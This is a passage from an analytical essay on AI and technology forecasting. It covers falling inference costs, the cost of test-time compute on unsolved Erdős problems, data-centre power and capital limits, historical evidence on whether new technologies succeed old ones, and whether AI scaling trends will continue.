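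To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the team looked at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps their price near the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the team found that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond still fell about 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That result depends on including only the best-value models, because the same calculation across all the open models in the sample showed no improvement.

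The cost of reaching any given score fell, but the cost of setting a new record rose three- to eighteenfold a year. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but beating the record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. This trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, about half the progress among best-value models was associated with higher spending. The association was much weaker for mathematics and software, possibly because RL had improved those skills without making each run more expensive.

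Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to build something closer to an official price index. From January 2025 to July 2026, models already on sale hardly became cheaper, but new models offered more capability at similar prices, so the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. The estimate ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks he used. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models arrived. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

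Even this larger fall is much smaller than Epoch's or Gundlach's, partly because an index averages over the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest models. Zhu's data also cover a later period. But the choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest capable models in his data fell in price by only about 37% to 57% a year per token.

The price per completed task matters most to a buyer, but Zhu could not establish whether it had fallen. In November 2026 he withdrew the result he had published in August. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in natural logarithms, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, all with ranges that include zero. The main problem is that he had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. He cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman,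 published by Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. He can't test this estimate with his data, which cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that business spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. She wanted business customers to stop counting tokens and pay only for completed work. Customers would then see the price of each task, and OpenAI would bear the cost when a model uses more tokens than expected.

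### Whether thinking stays expensive

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argues that forecasts based on the length of the tasks agents can do leave out what the work costs. If agents complete longer tasks only by using far more compute, the first successes may be too expensive to matter. Ord combines this with his argument that RL gives poor returns and works mainly by making longer thinking useful. Companies could then keep improving their models only by raising a cost they pay again on every task.

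Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these costs can be large at first but are unlikely to last. Developers can train a small model on a large one's reasoning, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with better software. On FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Although each token cost more, the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

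From such examples, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It imagines a piece of software that an AI system can first build for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Reaching $500 would take almost three years if the cost fell fivefold a year, and a little over four if it fell threefold.

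The reply has weaknesses, some of which Epoch acknowledges. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the savings. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however good its training. Zhu's index was flat in early 2026, which is another reason not to assume that a fivefold annual fall will continue, though the index doesn't measure whether models needed fewer tokens.

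Redwood Research objects to Ord on different grounds. It compares the cost of an agent with the cost of a person doing the same task, and finds that this ratio hasn't risen from one leading model to the next. Even when it caps spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every three months. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's finding that longer tasks use many more tokens per minute of human work. Part of the explanation may be that agents reread a lot of text, and companies charge much less for text that is reread.

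Ord's concern applies mostly to the first system that can do a task, while Epoch's evidence applies mostly to the same task a year or two later. Gundlach's results support both, since setting a record became more expensive while matching old scores became cheaper. The cost is therefore better understood as a delay between the first demonstration of a capability and its widespread use. It would slow progress itself if the research that leads to the next model needs the most expensive kind of reasoning.

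### A fixed budget for unsolved mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what test-time compute costs on very hard problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each model tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

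A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. A buyer also has to pay for the failed attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom estimate in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

That total counts each failed attempt as costing $300, the limit, but the failures cost $545 to $572 each. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs using the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000. Astra also solved a third problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

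Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, for more than $220,000 in compute.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest was spent on 56 problems that Astra tried two to five times each without solving any. As the coverage formula predicts, repeated attempts helped with problems 548 and 571, which Astra sometimes solved, but were wasted on problem 74, which it always solved, and on those it had almost no chance of solving.

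The number of solutions more than doubled when spending rose about elevenfold, but the budgets and setups varied, so this isn't a measured scaling law. The costs also include writing the proofs in Lean, which can take more work than finding them. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. AI could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve. Without knowing what those solutions cost, outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

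### Power, memory and capital

Amazon built one of the largest known AI data centres for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, it has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, or about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power.

Suppose the largest training run needs a site of this size today. Each year, chips get about 40% more energy-efficient and a dollar buys 49% more performance. The table shows what the largest run would need after three years if its compute kept growing fivefold a year, or slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing.

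| | Today | After 3 years at fivefold growth | After 3 years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.1 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| Capital cost | $35 billion | $1.3 trillion | $165 billion |

At fivefold growth, a single site would cost more than $1 trillion, OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's annual spending on hardware. Spreading the run over several sites would leave the total power and cost about the same. Running the same chips for longer could save some money, until it becomes better to wait for newer chips and methods. Growth in training compute therefore probably has to slow within a few years, unless hardware starts improving much faster. Slower growth would still require very large investments.

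Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic for much of this work. By May 2026 it made up nearly two thirds of the cost of components in AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. That growth may help explain why the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, as reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026.

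The supply of computing power is still growing, and Google controls more of it than any other company, largely through its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is almost three times the computing power of New Carlisle. But Epoch AI reported in May that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply.

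## Whether new technologies reliably take over from old ones

The limits on power, chips and capital would matter less if the industry could count on a new technology to arrive whenever an old one slowed. Many people believe it can, mainly because this has happened several times in computing. Researchers have tested parts of the idea on other products, from lamps to solar panels. Their results support extrapolating an established trend more than they support the belief that a successor will arrive on time.

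### Kurzweil's five paradigms

*Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes putting 49 famous computing devices from the past century on one exponential graph. They belonged to five kinds of hardware, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm, and computing power was growing exponentially long before it.

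Kurzweil thinks each paradigm follows an S-curve. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Computer makers then switched to transistors, which were already in use in radios. "Every time one paradigm ran out of steam another took over," he says in Edge's *The Singularity*. He argues that this should continue because researchers come under more pressure to develop an alternative once they can see the current technology approaching its limits.

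A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under certain conditions. Suppose a new technology takes over every seven years, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. Performance then doubles about every two years. If successors arrive every 14 years instead, or raise the ceiling only about threefold, the long-run growth rate halves, however steep each curve is. The theory doesn't specify the interval or the size of the increase. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the trends in chips and hard drives as sums of S-curves, much like the waves in Intel's chip density. But researchers can fit the later curves only once the successors exist.

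In a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to replace Moore's law. He acknowledged that "you can't necessarily anticipate which one will prevail", but he was sure that one of them would. That claim is hard to test, because almost any later improvement could count as the sixth paradigm.

Kurzweil expected circuits to become three-dimensional, with carbon nanotubes as his favourite candidate, and told Edge in 2002 that the change would come in 10 or 15 years. Memory makers did start stacking their circuits in that period, but in 2017 designers were still debating what to put on an extra layer of a processor. Computing kept improving, as he predicted, but mostly through running many flat chips and cores in parallel.

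### Growth at three levels

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argue in a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM that chips, complete computer systems and the number of users all have to grow exponentially, because any one that lags will hold back the other two.

Chips have an advantage over cars because a processor consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts. As these shrink, more of them fit on a chip and can carry out more steps of a calculation. Cars have no equivalent, and engineers know of no way to build one that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which would be about six doublings better than today's most efficient models.

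Users matter because they pay for the next generation. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a regularity known as Rock's law, so manufacturers need a growing market to recover it. Denning and Lewis model that market by supposing that each person who has adopted a technology persuades others at a rate $a$. With $n$ adopters in a population of $N$, a share $1-n/N$ has yet to adopt, which gives

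$$\frac{dn}{dt} = a\,n\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right), \qquad n(t) = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-at}}$$

if there is one adopter at the start. This is an S-curve. Early on, when almost nobody has adopted, it is nearly the same as the exponential $e^{at}$. Companies keep growing by moving to a newer technology when the old one approaches its midpoint, which Denning and Lewis call technology jumping.

The formula also shows why the jump is hard to time. With a population of a million and a growth rate of 1 per year, there are about 21,600 adopters after ten years, compared with 22,000 under unlimited exponential growth. The midpoint is less than four years away, but a ceiling is barely detectable in the sales figures.

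These equations explain why adoption of a single product speeds up and then levels off, but they don't model the arrival of the next technology. Denning and Lewis base their conclusion that exponential growth is likely to last for decades on the record of past jumps and on engineers' optimism about the alternatives to silicon, some of which they call controversial.

They also misstate the pace of that record. They report that Kurzweil's curve rose by 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000 and give the doubling time as 1.3 years, but a rise of that size is about 47 doublings, or one every 2.1 years. The fastest computers did double about every 1.3 years from 1965 to 2015, improving by 12 orders of magnitude. The two datasets cover different machines, but together they suggest that even in computing, the rate of improvement changed as new technologies replaced old ones.

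### Steps, waits and repeated crossings

In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis examined the history of 14 technologies in four markets and found that rival technologies overtook each other several times or not at all. In the standard account of technological change, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. They also found that performance typically stood still for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve for each technology.

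Gas-discharge lamps fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years with little progress, gas-discharge lamps improved enough to regain the lead. Anyone who mistook this plateau for the top of an S-curve would have given up on them too early.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) describe a similar contest between two kinds of computer monitor in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. Liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, while Samsung backed liquid crystals and became the world's largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors. An old technology can also survive alongside its successor. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021) write in *Ensuring market entry or survival during disruptive technology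 innovation* that disruption is frequent but "not a given", partly because some customers use both technologies.

Sood and James's team built a forecasting model, Step And Wait, around this irregular pattern. They tested it on 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets, including printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to customers, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

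The model forecasts how long a technology will wait for its next improvement and how large that improvement will be. Because a young technology has little history, the model combines its record with those of the other technologies. In the simplest version, the formula for the next wait amounts to a weighted average:

$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{w\,m + n\,\bar{T}}{w+n}$$

Here $m$ is the typical wait across all technologies, $\bar{T}$ is the average of this technology's own $n$ waits so far, and $w$ is a weight estimated from the data. Suppose the typical wait is 6 years, $w$ is 2, and a technology has improved twice, after waits averaging 3 years. The model predicts a wait of 4.5 years. After 20 improvements with the same average wait, it would predict 3.3 years. The model estimates the size of the next step in the same way. The forecast looks like a staircase. A fuller version adjusts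 both estimates for factors such as the technology's age and the number of competing technologies.

The team fitted each model to the data from before 2005, then forecast the last five years, 2005 to 2009. The table gives the typical error for the main models, in natural logarithms of performance.

| Model | Shape of the forecast | Error from past performance alone | Error with added characteristics |
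|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant growth rate | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Step And Wait | Staircase | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 | |

An error of 0.45 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.6, and an error of 0.13 by a factor of about 1.14. Surprisingly, a flat line, which assumes no improvement at all, gave better forecasts than the exponential or any of the S-curves, even when those models had the extra information. Many technologies didn't improve for most of the five years, so a curve that rose every year overshot. Over several decades, a forecast of no change would be badly wrong.

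Step And Wait did best overall, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. It was the most accurate model, or tied for first, on 10 of the 25 technologies. On the team's other measure, percentage error, adding the characteristics raised its error from 5% to 7%, while the flat line scored 6%. All the models' predictions for the light-emitting diode were off by a factor of three or four. The test also covered only one five-year period, which may have been unusually quiet for some markets.

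The team also found that when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, possibly because they had to share money and researchers. Having many candidates, such as Kurzweil's twenty paradigms, makes it more likely that at least one will work, but it may also slow each of them down.

### How well simple extrapolation has done

Forecasting a product's cost doesn't require knowing which design will win. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

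Wright's law, under which cost follows a power law in cumulative production (the total number of units made so far), gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well because production was growing exponentially in nearly every case. If cumulative production grows as $e^{gt}$ and cost falls as $e^{-mt}$, then cost follows a power law in cumulative production, with exponent $-m/g$.

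Suppose cumulative production grows 40% a year and cost falls 10% a year. Cost then falls about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the data fit a time trend and Wright's law equally well. Their predictions differ only if production growth changes. If it slows to 10% a year, the time trend still predicts a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law predicts about 3%. A trend that has been steady for decades may therefore depend on steady growth in investment and sales.

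The two laws don't provide independent confirmation when they agree. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors were in the same direction and of similar size in the vast majority of cases.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error of a simple extrapolation grows. They assume that each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

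$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

in units of the estimated variance of a year's shock. The term $\tau$ comes from the shocks still to come. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, and at long horizons it dominates. With only five yearly changes to go on, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted but were about twice as large, because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. Once they allowed for this carry-over, the formula fitted well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. They then applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their formula gives the following forecasts.

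| Years ahead | Median price per watt | Range with a 95% chance of including the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

In Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel prices, the top of the range after 17 years is about 60 times the bottom, even though the forecast uses 33 years of data from an unusually successful technology. The direction of the price change is much more certain than its size. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%.

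Technologies whose costs fell faster also tended to have larger shocks, so a trend such as Moore's law is much more uncertain than the price of a chemical that gets 5% cheaper every year.

The forecasts show little sign of a consistent bias. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years, but they had few forecasts that long. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that wind turbine costs, by contrast, tended to be lower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant.

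*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares two models for forecasting whether the best available performance on various measures would advance in a given year. The first used four facts about the history of each record, and the second added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. In tests covering each year from 2005 to 2023, the second model was usually worse at ranking which advances were likely, and too confident about the ones it rated most probable.

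These hindcasts provide the best evidence for a modest version of the succession claim. Price series for memory chips and solar panels span many changes of design, yet their trends stayed steady enough to be useful for forecasting. But Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks where a trend's rate changed, and no formula in these studies predicts when the next break will come.

### The technologies missing from the record

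Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they decided which ones to keep using the whole record, which a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have had.

Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013 solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had risen two- or threefold. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Coal prices have had no long-term trend in 150 years. The hindcasts measure how reliable a trend is only for technologies that turned out to have one, so they don't show how likely a new technology is to get cheaper at all.

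This problem is worse for claims about succession, because people notice a succession after growth has continued, then look back for the technologies that sustained it. Kurzweil's graph contains famous computers, and machines that led nowhere are less likely to become famous.

Suppose 1,000 fields each have a 50% chance of finding a successor whenever their main technology reaches a limit. After four such limits, about 62 fields will have found a successor every time. A historian who studies only those fields will see an unbroken record, but each field still has only a 50% chance of finding a successor at the next limit.

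There are also four transitions between Kurzweil's five paradigms. Even if he hadn't chosen computing because of its success, a field with a 70% chance of producing a successor at each transition would get through all four about a quarter of the time. The record alone is not enough to distinguish that field from one where a successor is practically certain.

A fair test would be to list technologies that are approaching their limits, then wait to see how many get a successor that keeps up the old rate of improvement. Nobody in this literature has done that on a large scale. The studies by Sood and his colleagues come closer than most because they follow the losing technologies in each market as well as the winners. They find long stagnation and reversals that a history of winners would leave out.

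### Where no successor kept the old pace

Clock speed is the clearest failure in computing. According to Denning and Lewis, it rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years, and then levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz. At the earlier pace, processors would have passed 400 gigahertz by 2017.

Denning and Lewis nonetheless count the move to multicore chips as a successful jump, relying on an observation by the computer scientist John Gustafson. The sequential part of a program limits how much sooner extra cores can finish it, but many users would rather process more data in the same time. Even if a tenth of the job has to run in sequence, 100 cores can do about 90 times as much work as one core when each runs the same program on its own share of a larger dataset. Multicore chips were therefore a successor to faster clock speeds for jobs like running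 a search engine or a neural network, but not for long calculations in which each step needs the previous result.

Air travel had one successful transition and then a failed one. In the 1950s jet engines replaced propellers and raised the cruising speed of airliners from roughly 300 miles an hour to more than 500. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew more than twice as fast as other jets, but it used a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom restricted its routes. Although the technology worked, too few customers would pay for it. Airlines retired Concorde without a replacement, and today's airliners are no faster than the early jets.

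In drug research, better tools didn't lead to more output for the money. Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over part of that period, DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection, with costs falling by more than half each year. Drug developers still had to do slower and more expensive work, such as clinical trials. Some of the decline may also reflect stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs.

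### What makes a successor more likely

A technology is less vulnerable to any one limit if engineers can improve it in several ways. Chip designers could shrink transistors, enlarge chips, add cores or use numbers with fewer bits, and they turned to some of these when others stopped working. Coal power offers far fewer options. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and its price shows no long-term decline. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would get only 2.5 times cheaper. Typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, and doubling that share would halve the fuel bill. By comparison, the price of solar panels has been halving about every seven and a half years.

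Nagy and colleagues found that technologies of all kinds improve roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, solar panels about 10% and milk about 2%. These findings contradict Denning and Lewis's suggestion that exponential growth may be unique to information technology because of its many identical parts. Identical parts probably help explain why computing improves so fast, but other products have improved steadily without them.

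Rising investment also matters. Under Rock's law, a chip factory costs 32 times as much after 20 years, and companies will pay for it only if they expect sales to grow. Production grew exponentially for nearly all the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, so their data contain few examples of what happens when that growth stops. A successor that requires much more money than its predecessor is therefore riskier than the smooth curves suggest.

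The unit of measurement also has to stay the same. Television prices have fallen slowly compared with transistor prices, but today's sets are also far better, so the price understates the progress. With successions, it is easier to overstate progress, because a curve can keep rising when an analyst switches to whichever measure is still improving, as with Huang's law. A claim that one technology has replaced another should name a measure that both can improve and that users still care about.

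A new technology is also more likely to take over if it already works somewhere. Transistors were on sale in radios before computer makers needed them, and liquid-crystal displays had been improving for decades before they beat the cathode-ray tube. By contrast, the carbon nanotubes that Kurzweil favoured in 2000 worked only in laboratories. Before the old technology reaches its limit, a forecaster can look for a rival that customers already buy and measure how fast it is improving.

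## Whether the succession of laws predicts AI progress

People who cite the succession of AI scaling laws usually expect AI to keep improving even if nobody yet knows what will drive it. This is a broader forecast than one about a rival technology they can already see.

That expectation combines three claims, each needing different evidence. The first and most modest is that researchers will find a new input to scale when scaling an old one stops yielding gains. The second, which is harder to show, is that they will find it soon enough to keep overall progress on trend. The third and most ambitious is that a forecaster can know in advance what the input will be and how much improvement each increase will bring. A government deciding whether to prepare for stronger AI may need only the first two, but a company deciding what kind of data centre to build needs the third.

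### Four changes of law

The earlier changes make a small sample, and they differ a good deal.

| Change | Who expected it | How long it took | The older law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster clocks to more cores | Some chip designers, by the 1990s | About a year | Stopped |
| Processors to graphics chips | Nvidia, as a bet on general computing | About eight years | Moore's law continued, more slowly |
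| Larger models to more data | Kaplan's team, who thought it was far off | Two years | Hoffmann's team corrected it |
| Pretraining to test-time compute | Jones and Noam Brown, from work on games | 18 months, or no time at all | Continued |

Clock speeds levelled off in 2004, and Intel was selling dual-core desktop chips a year later. Kunle Olukotun's group at Stanford had argued in 1996 for putting several processors on one chip. Graphics chips took longer to follow. Nvidia opened its GPUs to general programming in 2007, AlexNet showed their value for AI in 2012, and Huang announced his law in 2018, several years after the trend began.

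The change from model size to data hardly counts as a succession, because it corrected an error in the older law while increasing model size still improved performance.

The delay for test-time compute depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI released o1 18 months after GPT-4, but two months before outsiders learned from press reports that bigger models were disappointing.

Specialists had working versions of multicore processors, graphics chips and test-time search before the industry needed them, but it was much harder to predict which candidate would win. Kurzweil, for example, wrongly predicted that carbon nanotubes would. It was harder still to predict the slope of a new scaling law. Jones had measured how much extra test-time compute helped in Hex, but no one could infer from his result how much it would help a language model. All four changes were successes, so they don't show how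 often the search for a successor fails.

### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. Alexander grants the need for a new paradigm and gives numerical estimates of how long one would take to arrive.

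He lists the landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and test-time compute in 2024. He treats them as branches of a family tree, where the further back AGI splits off from today's models, the bigger the discovery required to reach it. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, would keep deep learning and drop language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

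To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes nobody understands: whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. He names the distribution behind it, a Pareto distribution, in a companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. In the version that matches his figures, if $a$ years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of another within $t$ years is

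$$P = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

The chance reaches one half when $t = a$ and one quarter when $t = a/3$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance that an equally important discovery arrives within three years. For deep learning, at 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years. The formula also reproduces a figure in the companion essay, where he dates the scaling era from 2019 and gives a 22% chance (2 ÷ 9) that it ends within two years.

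His arithmetic is right, but he writes that a process will "on average" last as long again, when under this formula that is the median remaining time. The average is infinite because very long remaining times are too common.

The results depend heavily on which landmark a forecaster starts from.

| Last comparable breakthrough | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Even chance within | Chance within 3 years |
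|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 5% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| Test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

This is good enough for Alexander's purpose, because even someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery as big as the transformer can't rule out one by 2029. But a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will stay on its present trend has to decide how big the next breakthrough must be, and the probability ranges from 5% to 60% depending on that decision.

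The formula also uses no information about AI. If people ask about the next breakthrough at random moments between two breakthroughs, a quarter of them will ask in the last quarter of the gap. They are the only ones for whom the next breakthrough comes within a third of the time already elapsed, so the 25% chance is correct whether the gap lasts a year or a century. It is no longer guaranteed to be correct if people are more likely to ask at some moments than at others, and interest in new paradigms does seem to peak when the current one is in trouble.

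Alexander considers two objections. One is that breakthroughs may get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown very fast, and he expects the next breakthrough sooner than Lindy's law implies. The other is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat because they already have the computers.

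He also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have no reason to gamble on a replacement for language models while these still turn compute into better results. If that stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" as companies try ideas they already have, and then scaling resumes from where it left off. Either way, he says, extrapolating the current trend gives the best forecast.

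The arrival of test-time compute fits that story well, but the eight-year gap between clock speeds levelling off and AlexNet doesn't. His companion essay also describes a succession that ended. Three or four kinds of engine in turn raised the airspeed record, which then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

He is more convincing about the opposite mistake, which is announcing the top of an S-curve too early. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth was about to level off, but it kept growing. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's measurements of AI and predicted a flattening, but the next model released scored above their curve.

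### What happened to the trend

Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over "at the same rate" as the old one. After the last change, though, progress got faster.

Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%.

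Seventeen data points give only a rough estimate of the size of the change. When Epoch refitted the lines to resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The bent line scored better than a single straight one in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters.

The date of the bend is some evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused it. Epoch's 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September.

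Part of the explanation is statistical. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions for the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so fitting them to the data moves the bend to an earlier date.

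In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the line for other models rises 6. The lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out, so, extended backwards, they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September 2024 would therefore produce a bend at roughly the same time as the one in April.

But the same data also suggest that the faster trend had another cause. Among models without reasoning training, the record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5. In the following year it rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6, and 3.5 of those points came before the end of June 2024. Single scores are uncertain by several points, and a lull after a model as far ahead as GPT-4 isn't surprising. Even so, progress in ordinary models seems to have sped up before reasoning models appeared. Epoch cautions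 that more test-time compute, heavier use of RL and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. Tillman thinks test-time scaling probably caused the faster trend. I think it explains most of the speedup, but not all of it.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch's fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for it and could have missed a change. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. The three measures that did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

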